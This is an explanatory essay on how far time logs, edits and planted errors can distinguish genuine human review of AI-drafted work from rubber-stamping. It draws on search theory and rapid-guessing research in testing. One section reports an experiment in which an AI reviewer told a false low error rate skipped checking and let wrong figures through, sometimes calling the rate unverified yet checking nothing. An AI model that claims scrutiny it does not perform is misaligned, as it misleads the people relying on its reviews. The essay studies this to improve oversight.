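# Telling genuine human judgment from rubber-stamping in AI-assisted work

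## What has to be shown, and what a process trace records

Many people at work and at university now put their names to text, code or analysis that an AI system drafted. The person responsible for checking, correcting or approving such work is its overseer. When someone later doubts that the overseer did the job, the evidence is usually a process trace, which is any record of how the person worked, such as the time they spent or the edits they made, rather than the finished work itself. How much a trace can prove depends on what has to be proved, which is harder to define than it seems.

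Suppose Ruth and Tomas, two managers at the same firm, must each approve the same AI-drafted sales report. Each opens it at ten o'clock, changes nothing and clicks "approve" six minutes later, so their records are identical apart from the name. The report is sound. Ruth compares the total with last quarter's as she reads, and a wrong figure would make her stop. Tomas scrolls to the end and would approve the report just as readily if the total were wrong.

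Tomas was rubber-stamping, meaning that he would have approved the output whether or not it was sound. Ruth exercised genuine judgment, meaning that she understood the output before approving it and would have changed or rejected it had it been seriously wrong. Both definitions depend on what the manager would have done with a seriously flawed report. Neither manager saw one, and a trace records only what a person did with the draft in front of them. Similarly, a smoke alarm's silence over a year without a fire is very weak evidence that the alarm works. The direct remedy is a planted error, a known mistake deliberately put into a draft to see whether the overseer catches it.

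Many cases fall between Ruth's and Tomas's, because people catch some errors and miss others. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people built small Python functions with an AI coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), almost nobody raised the defects that required checking a claim against its evidence. A reviewer can therefore exercise genuine judgment about the arithmetic while rubber-stamping the sources.

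An overseer also needs the power to act on her judgment. If she spots the wrong figure but cannot hold the report back, she will approve it anyway, which counts as rubber-stamping even though she is not at fault. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. The University of Kent's blog post *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* proposes testing both whether the person can recognise that the system has got something wrong and whether they have a clear way to put it right. Much the same question arises under legal standards for human review.

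### Five claims that a trace may have to support

People use process traces to support at least five different claims: that a human was present, attended to the work, understood it, influenced its substance, or originated the text. It is easy to confuse evidence of one with evidence of another.

Presence is the easiest to establish and the least informative. In a hypothetical case from the Kent post, a member of staff sees an AI system's summary of a student's enquiry above three buttons (approve, edit, refer), with dozens of cases waiting. A click on "approve" shows that the person was at the screen, but not whether they read anything. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for AI applications, draws the same distinction between ceremonial and substantive review, and warns that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent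 enough.

The coding experiment is most useful for studying attention without understanding. It yielded 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect. In 65 of them, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory test, so very few people accepted the code without further checks. In 23 attempts, the extra checking was only generic, such as rerunning the example that came with the task. In 35, participants produced output that could expose the defect, but in five of those they looked at the output and did not see what it meant. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 attempts. A session log would contain real checking even for the participant who told Dissanayake and colleagues, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation".

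Ruth understood the report but had no influence on it, where influence means how much the substance of the finished work depends on what the person decided. Her approval determined whether the report went out but added nothing to its content. If she had corrected a dozen commas, the trace would show more activity, but she would still have had no influence, because those are surface edits (changes to spelling, wording or layout) rather than meaning edits (changes to what the text says). This is not a failing in an overseer, since a sound draft needs no changes. A rule that required visible influence would push Ruth to make pointless edits.

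A person can also shape the substance of a text without originating its words. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes his own paper as a case of mixed origin. An AI model proposed early structures and titles and generated portions of early drafts; he chose the problem, decided which results to keep, threw out claims he judged inaccurate and rewrote most sections. On that account his influence was large, and the wording had more than one source. (The account is his own, and a reader has to take his word for it.)

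The five claims can't be ranked so that each one guarantees those below it. An overseer who strikes out a correct figure because it looks too high has influenced the report without understanding it, and a student can write every word of a muddled essay. Genuine judgment requires understanding and the readiness and power to act on it, regardless of the work's origin.

### What the traces physically record

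| Trace | What the software stores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | Two clock readings, one at opening and one at submission or approval | Everything in between, including whether anyone was looking |
| Edits | The characters that differ between the AI draft and the approved version | Who thought of the change, and why |
| Version history | Saved copies of the document, each with a time and usually an account name | Whatever came and went between two saves |
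| Keystroke log | Every key press with its time, often with cursor movements | Reading, thinking, and work on another device |
| Clicks | Which button, when, and from which account | Whether the person read what they accepted |

Time spent is the crudest of these measures because, as Lijo (2026) notes in *Counting the Bandages*, it does not show what the time achieved. Edits at least show that somebody did something, but their number is ambiguous because an overseer may be correcting things that were right. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and calls for qualitative review of cases alongside it.

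Keystroke logs are far denser. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) draws on 869 sessions in which people edited short scientific abstracts, and the logs contain 236,033 edits, or roughly 270 a session. Zhou, Chen and Chung (2026), in *IRIS*, built a version-history tool that uses a psychological model of writing to infer from the keystrokes which process the writer was engaged in. Such a label may well be right, but it is an inference from a log of keys and times.

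A log of clicks can preserve information that the finished document loses. In the writing tool behind *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), AI suggestions appeared in grey and entered the draft only when the writer deliberately accepted them. Accepted text then looked the same as the writer's own, but the log allowed an estimate of how much AI text went in. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a fully completed checklist can conceal poor review, so required fields and tick-boxes are weaker evidence than they seem.

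Commercial products combine several traces, and they differ in what they capture. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanly*, used public documentation to compare eight writing-record systems, including their own. All eight log text edits and can replay the document taking shape. Seven log pasting, and three log help from an AI assistant. Only the team's own product records when the writer leaves the window and comes back, so in the other seven, an hour of writing and an hour spent in another window with the document open could produce the same elapsed time.

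A process trace also does not record thought directly. In the coding experiment, participants who fixed the hidden defect spent 62% of their time not typing, against 43% for those who missed it, while typing rate, deletions and cursor travel did not distinguish the two groups. The pauses may partly be a result of finding the defect, since that creates extra work. Still, the best sign of careful checking in that log was a stretch with no recorded activity, and a break from work would look the same.

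### Why schools turned from detectors to process records

Universities turned to process records largely because detectors that judge finished text had proved unreliable. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it that July. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it recognised 26% of the AI writing in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human writing. In the same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Schnell reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and that the figure fell to 11.6% after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary.

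Those tools are old, and judging current ones by them would be unfair. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all the wholly AI-generated ones. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also reports very few false "AI" labels on essays from before ChatGPT, but GPTZero's error rate there rose about tenfold when the count included its "mixed" label and its less confident verdicts.

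Detectors now have trouble mainly with writing that mixes human and AI work. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 642 published abstracts in several ways, then ran the same two detectors on the originals and the rewrites. Neither detector flagged any original from 2013 to 2015. When the model only polished an existing abstract, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results, depending on the detector and the period. After the team passed the AI rewrites through a "humanizer", a program that rewords text to evade detection, fewer than 4% were still flagged. Published abstracts are not student essays, and the polishing went further than fixing grammar, so the exact rates may not carry over to a classroom. The ordering is still damaging, because someone who lets an AI tidy their own argument runs a higher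 risk of being flagged than someone who disguises a wholly generated one.

A better detector would not fully solve this, because the finished words do not contain their own history. Zhu and colleagues list four histories that a text-only detector cannot reliably tell apart:

- a human draft with AI polish
- a human draft that an AI translated
- human prose that happens to sound like AI
- an AI draft with human polish

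A university might permit some of these and punish others. Several institutions have given up on detection, including UCLA and UC San Diego in 2024, Waterloo in September 2025 and Curtin in January 2026 (Aformeziem, 2026, *Catching the wrong students*).

Process records became an alternative to AI detectors, and sometimes an accused student's only defence. Daily Maverick (2025) describes a student whose university told her that Turnitin's detector had flagged 30% of her text, then demanded multiple drafts, Google Docs version history or reports from other detectors. Karr and colleagues recommend drafts and revision histories, along with the author's own explanation. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, advises against using detectors at all, but notes that process tracking has limitations and risks of its own.

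All of that argument was about whether the student wrote the text. That question matters much less where a university or employer permits AI drafting. Everyone at Ruth's firm knows that a machine wrote the sales report. The firm needs to know whether she understood it and, where it needed changing, whether her decisions shaped what it said. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) describes how a text was produced separately from how someone reviewed it, since an AI-generated paragraph may have had a full expert review or none.

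The record-keeping tools do not fully reflect that shift. Zhu and colleagues define writing authenticity as a match between how a document was produced and what people claim about its authorship and AI use. A certificate could meet that standard perfectly without showing any difference between Ruth and Tomas.

### False alarms, misses and base rates

Suppose the firm nevertheless builds a test out of process traces and uses it to flag suspicious approvals. The test can flag genuine work as rubber-stamped (a false alarm) or pass rubber-stamped work as genuine (a miss). If the firm's overseers make 2,000 approvals in a year and rubber-stamp 100 of them, the test might catch 90 of those 100 and wrongly flag 5% of the other 1,900, which is 95. Only 90 of the 185 flags, or 49%, would then be right, even though the test sounds very accurate. A manager who disciplined an overseer for each flag would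 be wrong slightly more often than right.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. A flag is 18 times as probable after a rubber stamp (90%) as after genuine judgment (5%), a multiple called the likelihood ratio. Before the flag, the odds that a given approval was a rubber stamp were 100 to 1,900, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 18 gives 18 to 19, just short of even. The test is more reliable when it doesn't flag an approval, since only 10 of the 1,815 unflagged approvals are rubber stamps. If overseers had rubber-stamped half of the 2,000 approvals, about 95% of the test's flags would be correct.

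A firm can calculate the 90% and the 5% only from approvals already known to be genuine or rubber stamps, and whether an approval is genuine depends on what the overseer would have done with a bad draft. A firm that has only traces cannot calculate either figure, or the overall share of approvals that are rubber stamps.

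## What review time and edits can show in principle

The firm can't get the missing figures from its logs, but it can estimate what they would be if checking followed a simple rule. These estimates give some idea of how much a record of review times or edits could reveal under favourable conditions.

### Checking as a search

The simplest rule treats checking as a search for a hidden object. Suppose a draft contains one error, and the reviewer looks for it steadily with no idea where it is likely to be. At each moment she has the same chance of coming across it, however long she has already looked. Her chance of finding it within V minutes is then

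1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the mean time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, two minutes of checking will find the error 33% of the time, five minutes 63% and ten minutes 86%. Each extra minute adds less than the one before it.

The formula comes from naval warfare. Hohzaki dates the academic study of search to *Search and Screening*, the 1946 book in which Bernard Koopman set out methods from the US Navy's anti-submarine operations. Koopman (1957) later published the relevant part of the theory, on how best to divide a limited search effort. A single-author preprint by Lijo from October 2026 applies the theory to people checking AI drafts.

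Whether the formula fits a given search has to be tested. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) found it realistic for many military uses and a poor fit for others. It works well for a small bright spot on a plain background. In cluttered scenes, according to *What probability distribution describes search?* (Friedman, Mark and Skirlo, 2019), the curve keeps its shape but levels off below 100%, because some observers never find the target however long they look. Observers also differ greatly in speed. In one experiment with 42 observers, the fastest searched 75% to 85% faster than the average.

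The best evidence on professional inspectors comes from airports. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger had 416 screeners judge 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. An exponential search curve fitted the timing of their correct detections well (an average r² of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect fit). The curve also separates two ways of missing a bomb. More time would help a screener who has not yet come across the bomb, but not one who has looked straight at it without recognising it. Some participants in the coding experiment missed defects in the second way. If Ruth can recognise only 80% of the errors she looks at, her chance of catching an error in ten minutes is 69%, instead of the 86% it would be if she recognised them all, and even a whole day would not raise it above 80%.

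V counts only the minutes spent searching for errors, while time on task can include minutes spent on other things. If Ruth searched for all six of her minutes, she would catch an error about 70% of the time, while Tomas, who did no searching in his six minutes, would catch none. Time on task can therefore set only an upper limit on how much checking took place. That limit is useful when it is very low. If κ really is five minutes, somebody who approves the report after ten seconds had at most a 3% chance of finding an error. Tests for rapid guesses in educational research rely on much the same reasoning.

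However, κ depends on the reviewer as well as the document. A manager who knows last quarter's total by heart might spot a wrong one in seconds. The airport screeners who had taken a computer training course cleared a safe bag in 8.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.0 for the rest. They were also far better at telling safe bags from dangerous ones, so ranking the two groups by time spent would have put the better group last.

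### How long a sensible reviewer would check

Checking costs time, so a reviewer should stop at some point even though an error may remain. Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error, R the minutes it takes to repair one, and c the minutes it costs someone later if the error gets through. Lijo has the reviewer choose V to make the expected total as small as possible:

V + q × [chance of finding it × R + chance of missing it × c]

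One more minute of checking costs a minute. What it saves is the chance that there is an error and that this is the minute in which she finds it, multiplied by c − R, the saving from a catch. That expected saving shrinks as she goes on, and she should stop when it falls to one minute. Solving for that moment gives

best checking time = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

and ln is the natural logarithm. The threshold q† is the error rate at which even the first minute of checking only just pays for itself. Below it, the best checking time is zero.

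If κ = 5, a repair takes ten minutes and a missed error takes ten hours to put right, then q† is 5/590, or 0.85%. The formula then gives the following.

| Share of drafts with an error | Best checking time | Chance of catching an error | Share of drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
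| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that the finished work has no fewer errors as the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, because the reviewer checks less and this offsets the whole improvement. Quality improves only once the AI is so good that she stops checking altogether.

The second column matters more for reading a log. A 50-second review is negligent if one draft in ten is wrong, but exactly right if one in a hundred is. The stakes matter just as much. If a missed error took one hour to fix instead of ten, q† would rise to 10%, and a reviewer would have no reason to check drafts that are wrong one time in ten. The log records neither the error rate nor the stakes.

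People seem to adjust in roughly this way. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described checking less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when the system had been right for a while. Some did this on purpose, while others realised only afterwards, in one case when an AI cited an article that did not exist. The interviewees also described long exchanges in which they typed little more than "yes", "no" or a request to fix whatever had failed. A log of such an exchange would show plenty of activity, even though the person had checked very little.

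### When skipping the check makes sense

The bottom row of the table raises an awkward question. Is a reviewer who rationally decides not to check still rubber-stamping?

On the definition used so far, she is, and having a good reason doesn't make her approval stronger evidence about the draft. But it may well change whether anyone should blame her. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) points out that nobody can call a person over-reliant on a machine without first defining how much checking would be optimal. Its example is a factory inspector searching for the one chocolate bar in several hundred that the AI might have missed, which is probably not a good use of the inspector's time.

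The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS) takes a stricter position in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated. The two positions are compatible. A firm can sensibly decide to let some AI reports go out unread, and the judgment then lies with whoever made that decision. But it can't sensibly collect a signature on each report and later present the signatures as proof that somebody read them.

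How much checking is rational also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a missed error causes Tomas embarrassment equivalent to losing half an hour, while the firm loses ten hours. Putting 30 minutes into the formula instead of 600 raises his personal threshold to 25%. With one draft in ten wrong, he does best by checking nothing, while the firm would want him to check for 12 minutes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this conflict in a closely related model, in which a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result. Some workers in the model become less valuable to their employer once they have AI, even though they reason correctly and have no bias towards the machine. A tiny difference in how well two workers verify can also lead one to check carefully and the other not to check at all.

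A reviewer who skips the check because "it's nearly always right" also needs evidence of the error rate. Lijo calculates that someone would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind, and find no errors in any of them, to be 95% confident that the rate is below the 0.85% threshold. Few people who have stopped checking could point to evidence like that.

### Over-trust is faster and worse

Suppose the reviewer believes that one draft in a hundred contains an error, when the true rate is one in ten. She checks each draft for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes, and the share of drafts that go out wrong rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. Her recorded time falls by about 12 minutes per draft, including the time she no longer spends on repairs. Someone else loses about 46 minutes per draft to the extra errors, so the net loss is around 34 minutes. Lijo's general expression for this loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m),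 where the reviewer underestimates the error rate by a factor of m but still checks a little.

Trusting the AI too little does much less harm than trusting it too much. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is spends about seven minutes per draft on needless checking. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) found a similar asymmetry in a model of workers who divide limited effort among projects. Workers who overrate the AI withdraw effort too fast, and over some range a more capable AI makes the combined output worse. If they underrate it, a better AI still improves the output, but more slowly.

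A short review is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because both over-trust and justified trust in a good system produce short reviews. Any firm that rewards speed will reward both kinds of trust.

The model assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs work, and that the reviewer sets her checking time in advance to minimise total expected loss, including loss to other people. Under these assumptions, over-trust never makes a review slower or its result better, whatever the shape of the detection curve. The exact amounts, and the constant 0.85% in the table, also depend on the detection curve being exponential. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error she finds, the share of drafts that go out wrong falls from 0.84% when 2% of drafts start out wrong to 0.60% when 30% do.

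The assumption about minimising cost is the one I would doubt first for real people.

In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) had ten students inspect printed circuit boards under different defect rates and costs. The students searched each board systematically and stopped after one or two complete passes. When they were looking for a single fault, only the type of fault affected how long they took, not the defect rate or the costs. Stopping after whole passes is not the smooth adjustment that the table describes, but it can still be optimal for someone who searches systematically. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* derives the best stopping times for that kind of search.

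Treating κ as fixed is also a problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so verifying very accurate output can take more effort. In the search model, κ would then grow as the AI improved. If κ doubled to ten minutes, the threshold would also double, to 1.7%, and a sensible reviewer would stop checking sooner.

### A test on AI reviewers

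Lijo tested the over-trust prediction on AI reviewers instead of people. Each draft was a short brief with nine financial figures, three for each of three companies, and contained either no error or one deliberately wrong figure. The reviewer, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking all nine figures took nine lookups. In its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. With those values, checking every figure saves time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

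In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the reviewer had the true rate, it passed no wrong figures. When Lijo gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later.

The whole effect came from the reviewer checking less. Across all versions of this comparison, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. Written scepticism in a review log is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer checked anything, at least for this model.

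In 96% of the reviews where the reviewer had the true error rate, it made either nine lookups or none, and it switched between the two close to the break-even rate. Its effort did not change gradually, as the formula implies it should.

None of this is direct evidence about people, as Lijo acknowledges. The reviewer had the costs and an error rate in its instructions and used them to calculate its answer. Employees seldom know either number, and they get tired and bored. They can also look at an error without seeing it, which this reviewer never did. The closest human evidence that Lijo cites is a study of management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They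 may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have thought that an experimental task did not deserve much checking. The published data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What an unedited approval shows

In another part of the experiment, Lijo gave the reviewer 20 unaltered AI drafts and no information about how reliable they were. It checked every line and corrected nothing because nothing was wrong, so an edit log would have been blank.

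A single unedited approval gives a firm almost no evidence about whether the reviewer was attentive. If 10% of drafts are wrong, an attentive reviewer who corrects 80% of those and edits nothing else will edit 8% of all drafts and leave 92% unchanged, while an inattentive reviewer who never edits will leave 100% unchanged. An unedited approval is therefore 0.92 times as probable from the attentive reviewer as from the inattentive one, a likelihood ratio close to 1.

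A long run of unedited approvals is stronger evidence than a single one, because the ratios multiply. The attentive reviewer would approve fifty drafts in a row without an edit with probability 0.92^50, or about 1.5%, so such a run is about 65 times as likely from an inattentive reviewer. If one reviewer in twenty at the firm is inattentive, the odds that this reviewer is inattentive are 65 to 19 after the run, or about 77%. That would justify a closer look at the reviewer's work, but hardly justify firing them.

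Edit records become less informative as the AI improves, because there is less to correct. If only 1% of drafts are wrong, the attentive reviewer leaves 99.2% of all drafts unedited, and the same fifty unedited approvals favour inattention by only about 1.5 to 1. If one reviewer in twenty is inattentive, those approvals raise the probability that this reviewer is inattentive from 5% to about 7%. Matching the earlier ratio of 65 to 1 would take roughly 520 unedited approvals.

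Even that overstates what edits can show, because it assumes that the attentive reviewer keeps checking as hard as before. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who followed the table above would cut her checking to 50 seconds and catch only 15% of the errors. Fifty unedited approvals would then favour inattention by less than 1.1 to 1, so her edits would barely distinguish her from someone who never checks, even though she is checking as much as she should.

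If the attentive reviewer catches 40% of errors instead of 80%, the original ratio of 65 to 1 falls to about 8 to 1. Experiments with planted errors can measure how often human reviewers catch them. Errors may also come in clusters, for instance when the AI handles a new type of report badly. In that case, fifty drafts from a quiet month provide less information than fifty independent ones.

The weakest assumption is that the attentive reviewer edits only errors. Many careful people also reword sentences they dislike. If the attentive reviewer in the model did so in 30% of drafts, ten unedited approvals would favour inattention by about 80 to 1, and a manager like Ruth, who leaves sound prose alone, would look inattentive within a fortnight. In the model, a single correction also proves attention, because the inattentive reviewer never edits. Real inattentive reviewers can change a comma,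 so the firm has to examine the draft to tell a needless edit from a real correction.

The firm would run into the same difficulty if it ignored edits and judged reviewers by how often their finished work turns out to be wrong. At a 1% error rate, the attentive reviewer sends out 0.2% of drafts with an error and the inattentive one 1%, and detecting that gap would take a great many audited drafts. Rare errors also make it expensive to motivate checking through pay. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if an employer pays a fixed amount per correct output, the payment needed to keep a worker checking grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. Better-designed schemes based on accuracy may slow that growth, but the required payment still rises without limit as errors disappear.

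Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had earlier found a version of this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a rational manager might respond by doing without human review, or even by choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps reviewers attentive.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in some of the AI's outputs and paying a bonus to workers who correct them. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not how many the AI makes. Planted errors also give evidence of whether a reviewer is attentive. Of the reviewers described above, the attentive one misses a planted error 20% of the time and the inattentive one always does, so each miss favours inattention by 5 to 1. Three misses in a row favour it by 125 to 1, nearly twice the ratio from the fifty unedited approvals.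 These ratios are the same whether the AI gets one draft in ten wrong or one in a thousand.

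## Response times in educational tests

Educational testing has the longest record of inferring effort from time. Computer-based tests log how long each person takes on each question, and researchers look for rapid guesses, which are answers given too quickly for the person to have read and considered the question. Schnipke described the pattern in 1995 on a strictly timed test, where people guess because time is running out. Much of the research since then has dealt with low-stakes tests, whose results matter to a school or a government but not to the student. Tomas is in much the same position as these students, because he would bear only a small part of the harm from a wrong sales report.

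### Response time effort

Wise and Kong (2005) turned these times into a score for each test-taker, called response time effort. Each question has a time threshold, and the score is the share of a person's answers that took longer than that question's threshold. Researchers often treat a score below 0.90 as a sign that the person was not really trying.

Suppose Leila takes a six-question test. One common rule sets each question's threshold at 10% of the mean time all students spent on it, with a maximum of ten seconds. The table shows the results for her answers under that rule, a 20% version of it, and a fixed threshold of five seconds.

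| Question | Mean time, all students | Leila's time | 10% rule | 20% rule | Fixed 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 s | 31 s | slow enough | slow enough | slow enough |
| 2 | 60 s | 4 s | rapid | rapid | rapid |
| 3 | 25 s | 3 s | slow enough | rapid | rapid |
| 4 | 90 s | 72 s | slow enough | slow enough | slow enough |
| 5 | 120 s | 9 s | rapid | rapid | slow enough |
| 6 | 50 s | 210 s | slow enough | slow enough | slow enough |
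| Response time effort | | | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

Leila gets the same score under the 10% rule and the fixed threshold, but the two rules classify questions 3 and 5 differently. Question 6 counts in her favour under all three rules, although she may have spent most of those three and a half minutes on something else.

Real averages tend to be much higher than Leila's. On Indiana's state mathematics test in 2018–19, which had no time limit and no consequences for the student, average response time effort under the 10% rule was 0.991 in grade 3 and 0.980 in grade 8, with more than 82,000 students in each grade. Even so, 5.7% of the eighth-graders scored below 0.90. Changing from the 10% rule to a 20% rule lowered the grade 3 average only to 0.978 but cut the share of third-graders with a perfect score from 86% to 62%.

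### How accurate fast answers are

Calling fast answers guesses would be circular if response time were the only evidence. Wise and Kuhfeld, in *What Happens When Test Takers Disengage?*, offer further evidence from MAP Growth, a test that many American schools use. Answers given in less than the minimum time needed to understand the question were markedly less accurate. High achievers were right more often than low achievers on slower answers, as expected, but this relationship generally disappeared among the very fast ones.

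The third and most telling kind of evidence is that students who answered very fast tended to avoid the first and last options. They were right about a third of the time when the correct answer was B, but only about a seventh of the time when it was D. Students who had read the question would have no reason to do so much worse when the correct answer was last.

Accuracy "falls to chance" when it drops to the level people would reach by choosing without regard to content. If there are four options and the correct answers fall equally often on A, B, C and D, that level averages 25%, though it can be well above or below 25% on any single question.

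The Indiana results fit this pattern for weaker students but not for stronger ones. Among eighth-graders in the lower half by ability, the multiple-choice answers that the 10% rule marked as rapid guesses were right about as often as random guesses would be. In the top fifth of students, more than half of such answers were right. If guesses are right 25% of the time, at least a third of those answers must have come from students who worked out the answer quickly or already knew it, since even a mix of one-third correct considered answers and two-thirds guesses would be only 50% right.

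Only 0.18% of eighth-graders in the top performance band gave enough fast answers to score below 0.90. But when one of them did answer fast, labeling the answer a guess was often wrong. Strong students seldom guess, so a larger share of their fast answers come from knowing the material. An expert who quickly reviews work in her own field may well be mislabeled in the same way.

### Where to set the threshold

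The simplest rule sets the same minimum time for every question. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) compared several methods for a survey of physics knowledge and settled on five seconds, dropping students who answered more than 10% of the questions faster than that. A fixed minimum ignores the fact that a long passage takes longer to read than a one-line sum. A tester can instead use the number of characters in each question to estimate how long a typical reader would need, which requires no data on how long people took.

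A percentage of the mean time adjusts to each question, but there is no strong theoretical reason to choose 10% over 20%.

Mixture models have a better rationale. They treat the recorded times as a mix of two populations, guesses and considered answers. In the most common version, the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve in each population. The researcher fits both curves and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the two peaks. *Question Type, Cognitive Load, and CEFR Alignment* (2026) used a simpler related method on an app for English grammar exercises. Its researchers smoothed the distribution of times for multiple-choice questions, found the first dip at 1.04 seconds and discarded the 5,662 faster answers. Only three answers to the drag-and-drop and fill-in-the-gap questions took less than a second. The researchers suspected that the app's timer and leaderboard had encouraged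 the mindless clicking. Many questions have no dip between guesses and considered answers, especially when a considered answer is quick.

Other methods also use accuracy. The cumulative proportion method sets the threshold at the longest response time at which all the answers given so far are, taken together, no more accurate than chance. This relies on guessers scoring at the chance rate, but they often don't because they prefer middle options.

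The choice matters a good deal for individuals and very little for averages. Rios and Deng (2021), in *Does the choice of response time threshold procedure substantially affect inferences*, combined 19 studies that had each tried at least two methods on the same data. The methods disagreed about how many test-takers were rapid guessers (people who guessed on at least a tenth of the questions) by an average of 0.35 on a scale called Cohen's h. That is roughly the gap between flagging 10% of people and flagging 23%. Thresholds that ignored the recorded times generally flagged the fewest. Yet once researchers had removed the flagged answers, the choice of method made almost no difference to how hard the questions appeared, and it moved average test scores by only 0.05 standard deviations. (The figure for scores comes from just two studies.)

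The methods' results differ most for individuals, so a rough threshold is good enough for a school system that wants an average, but not for a manager who wants to know about one person, such as Tomas.

### The errors that remain at the best threshold

Nobody knows for certain which answers on a real test were guesses. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, therefore generated 432,000 artificial data sets with known guesses, using parameters partly drawn from a real vocabulary test with very short questions. For each data set, they found the response-time threshold that misclassified the fewest answers, then compared it with the thresholds from five practical methods.

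Even the best threshold made errors, because some guesses are slower than some considered answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers were guesses. When guesses typically took 0.09 seconds and considered answers 1.8 seconds, the best threshold misclassified 15 answers, missing 13 guesses and flagging two considered answers as guesses. When guessers typically glanced at the question first and took 0.67 seconds, the best threshold misclassified 60 answers, missing 56 guesses and flagging four considered answers.

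| Typical guess | Share of answers that are guesses | Errors at the best threshold | Share of guesses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 s | 5% | 0.8% | 14% |
| 0.09 s | 10% | 1.5% | 13% |
| 0.67 s | 5% | 3.1% | 60% |
| 0.67 s | 10% | 6.0% | 56% |

The threshold missed most of the guesses, even though the overall error rate was only 6%. Considered answers outnumbered guesses by at least nine to one, so a low threshold minimised total errors but let many guesses through. Flagged answers were usually guesses, but the absence of a flag was only weak evidence that an answer was considered.

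The figures for slower guesses depend heavily on how much guessing times are assumed to vary. Holopainen and colleagues assumed a very wide spread, so about a quarter of the slower guesses took longer than a typical considered answer. They acknowledge that such answers may not count as rapid guesses at all. With a narrower spread, the share would have been about 2%, and a threshold would have worked much better.

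However, real data give no reason to expect fewer errors. In an earlier study, the team measured how fast students could react in a separate task and used that speed to decide which answers were guesses. By this standard, the threshold methods misclassified between 8.0% and 16.4% of answers. The standard was incomplete because it could detect only wholly thoughtless guesses.

In simulated data sets with no guessing, the cumulative proportion method still produced a plausible-looking threshold 13.6% of the time, mostly on hard questions that able students answered faster than weaker ones. A firm using a similar method could therefore wrongly flag reviewers for rubber-stamping even if all of them were diligent. The mixture methods almost never produced a threshold when there was no guessing, and the best of them came close to the ideal threshold, so the team recommends using a mixture model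 alongside the accuracy-based method.

### Why a long time shows so little

Young adults need almost half a second, on average, to press the correct key in a simple reaction test. Someone who answers a written question faster than that can hardly have read it. For longer questions, reading speed gives a higher minimum time, but a less exact one, because people skim and some read much faster than others.

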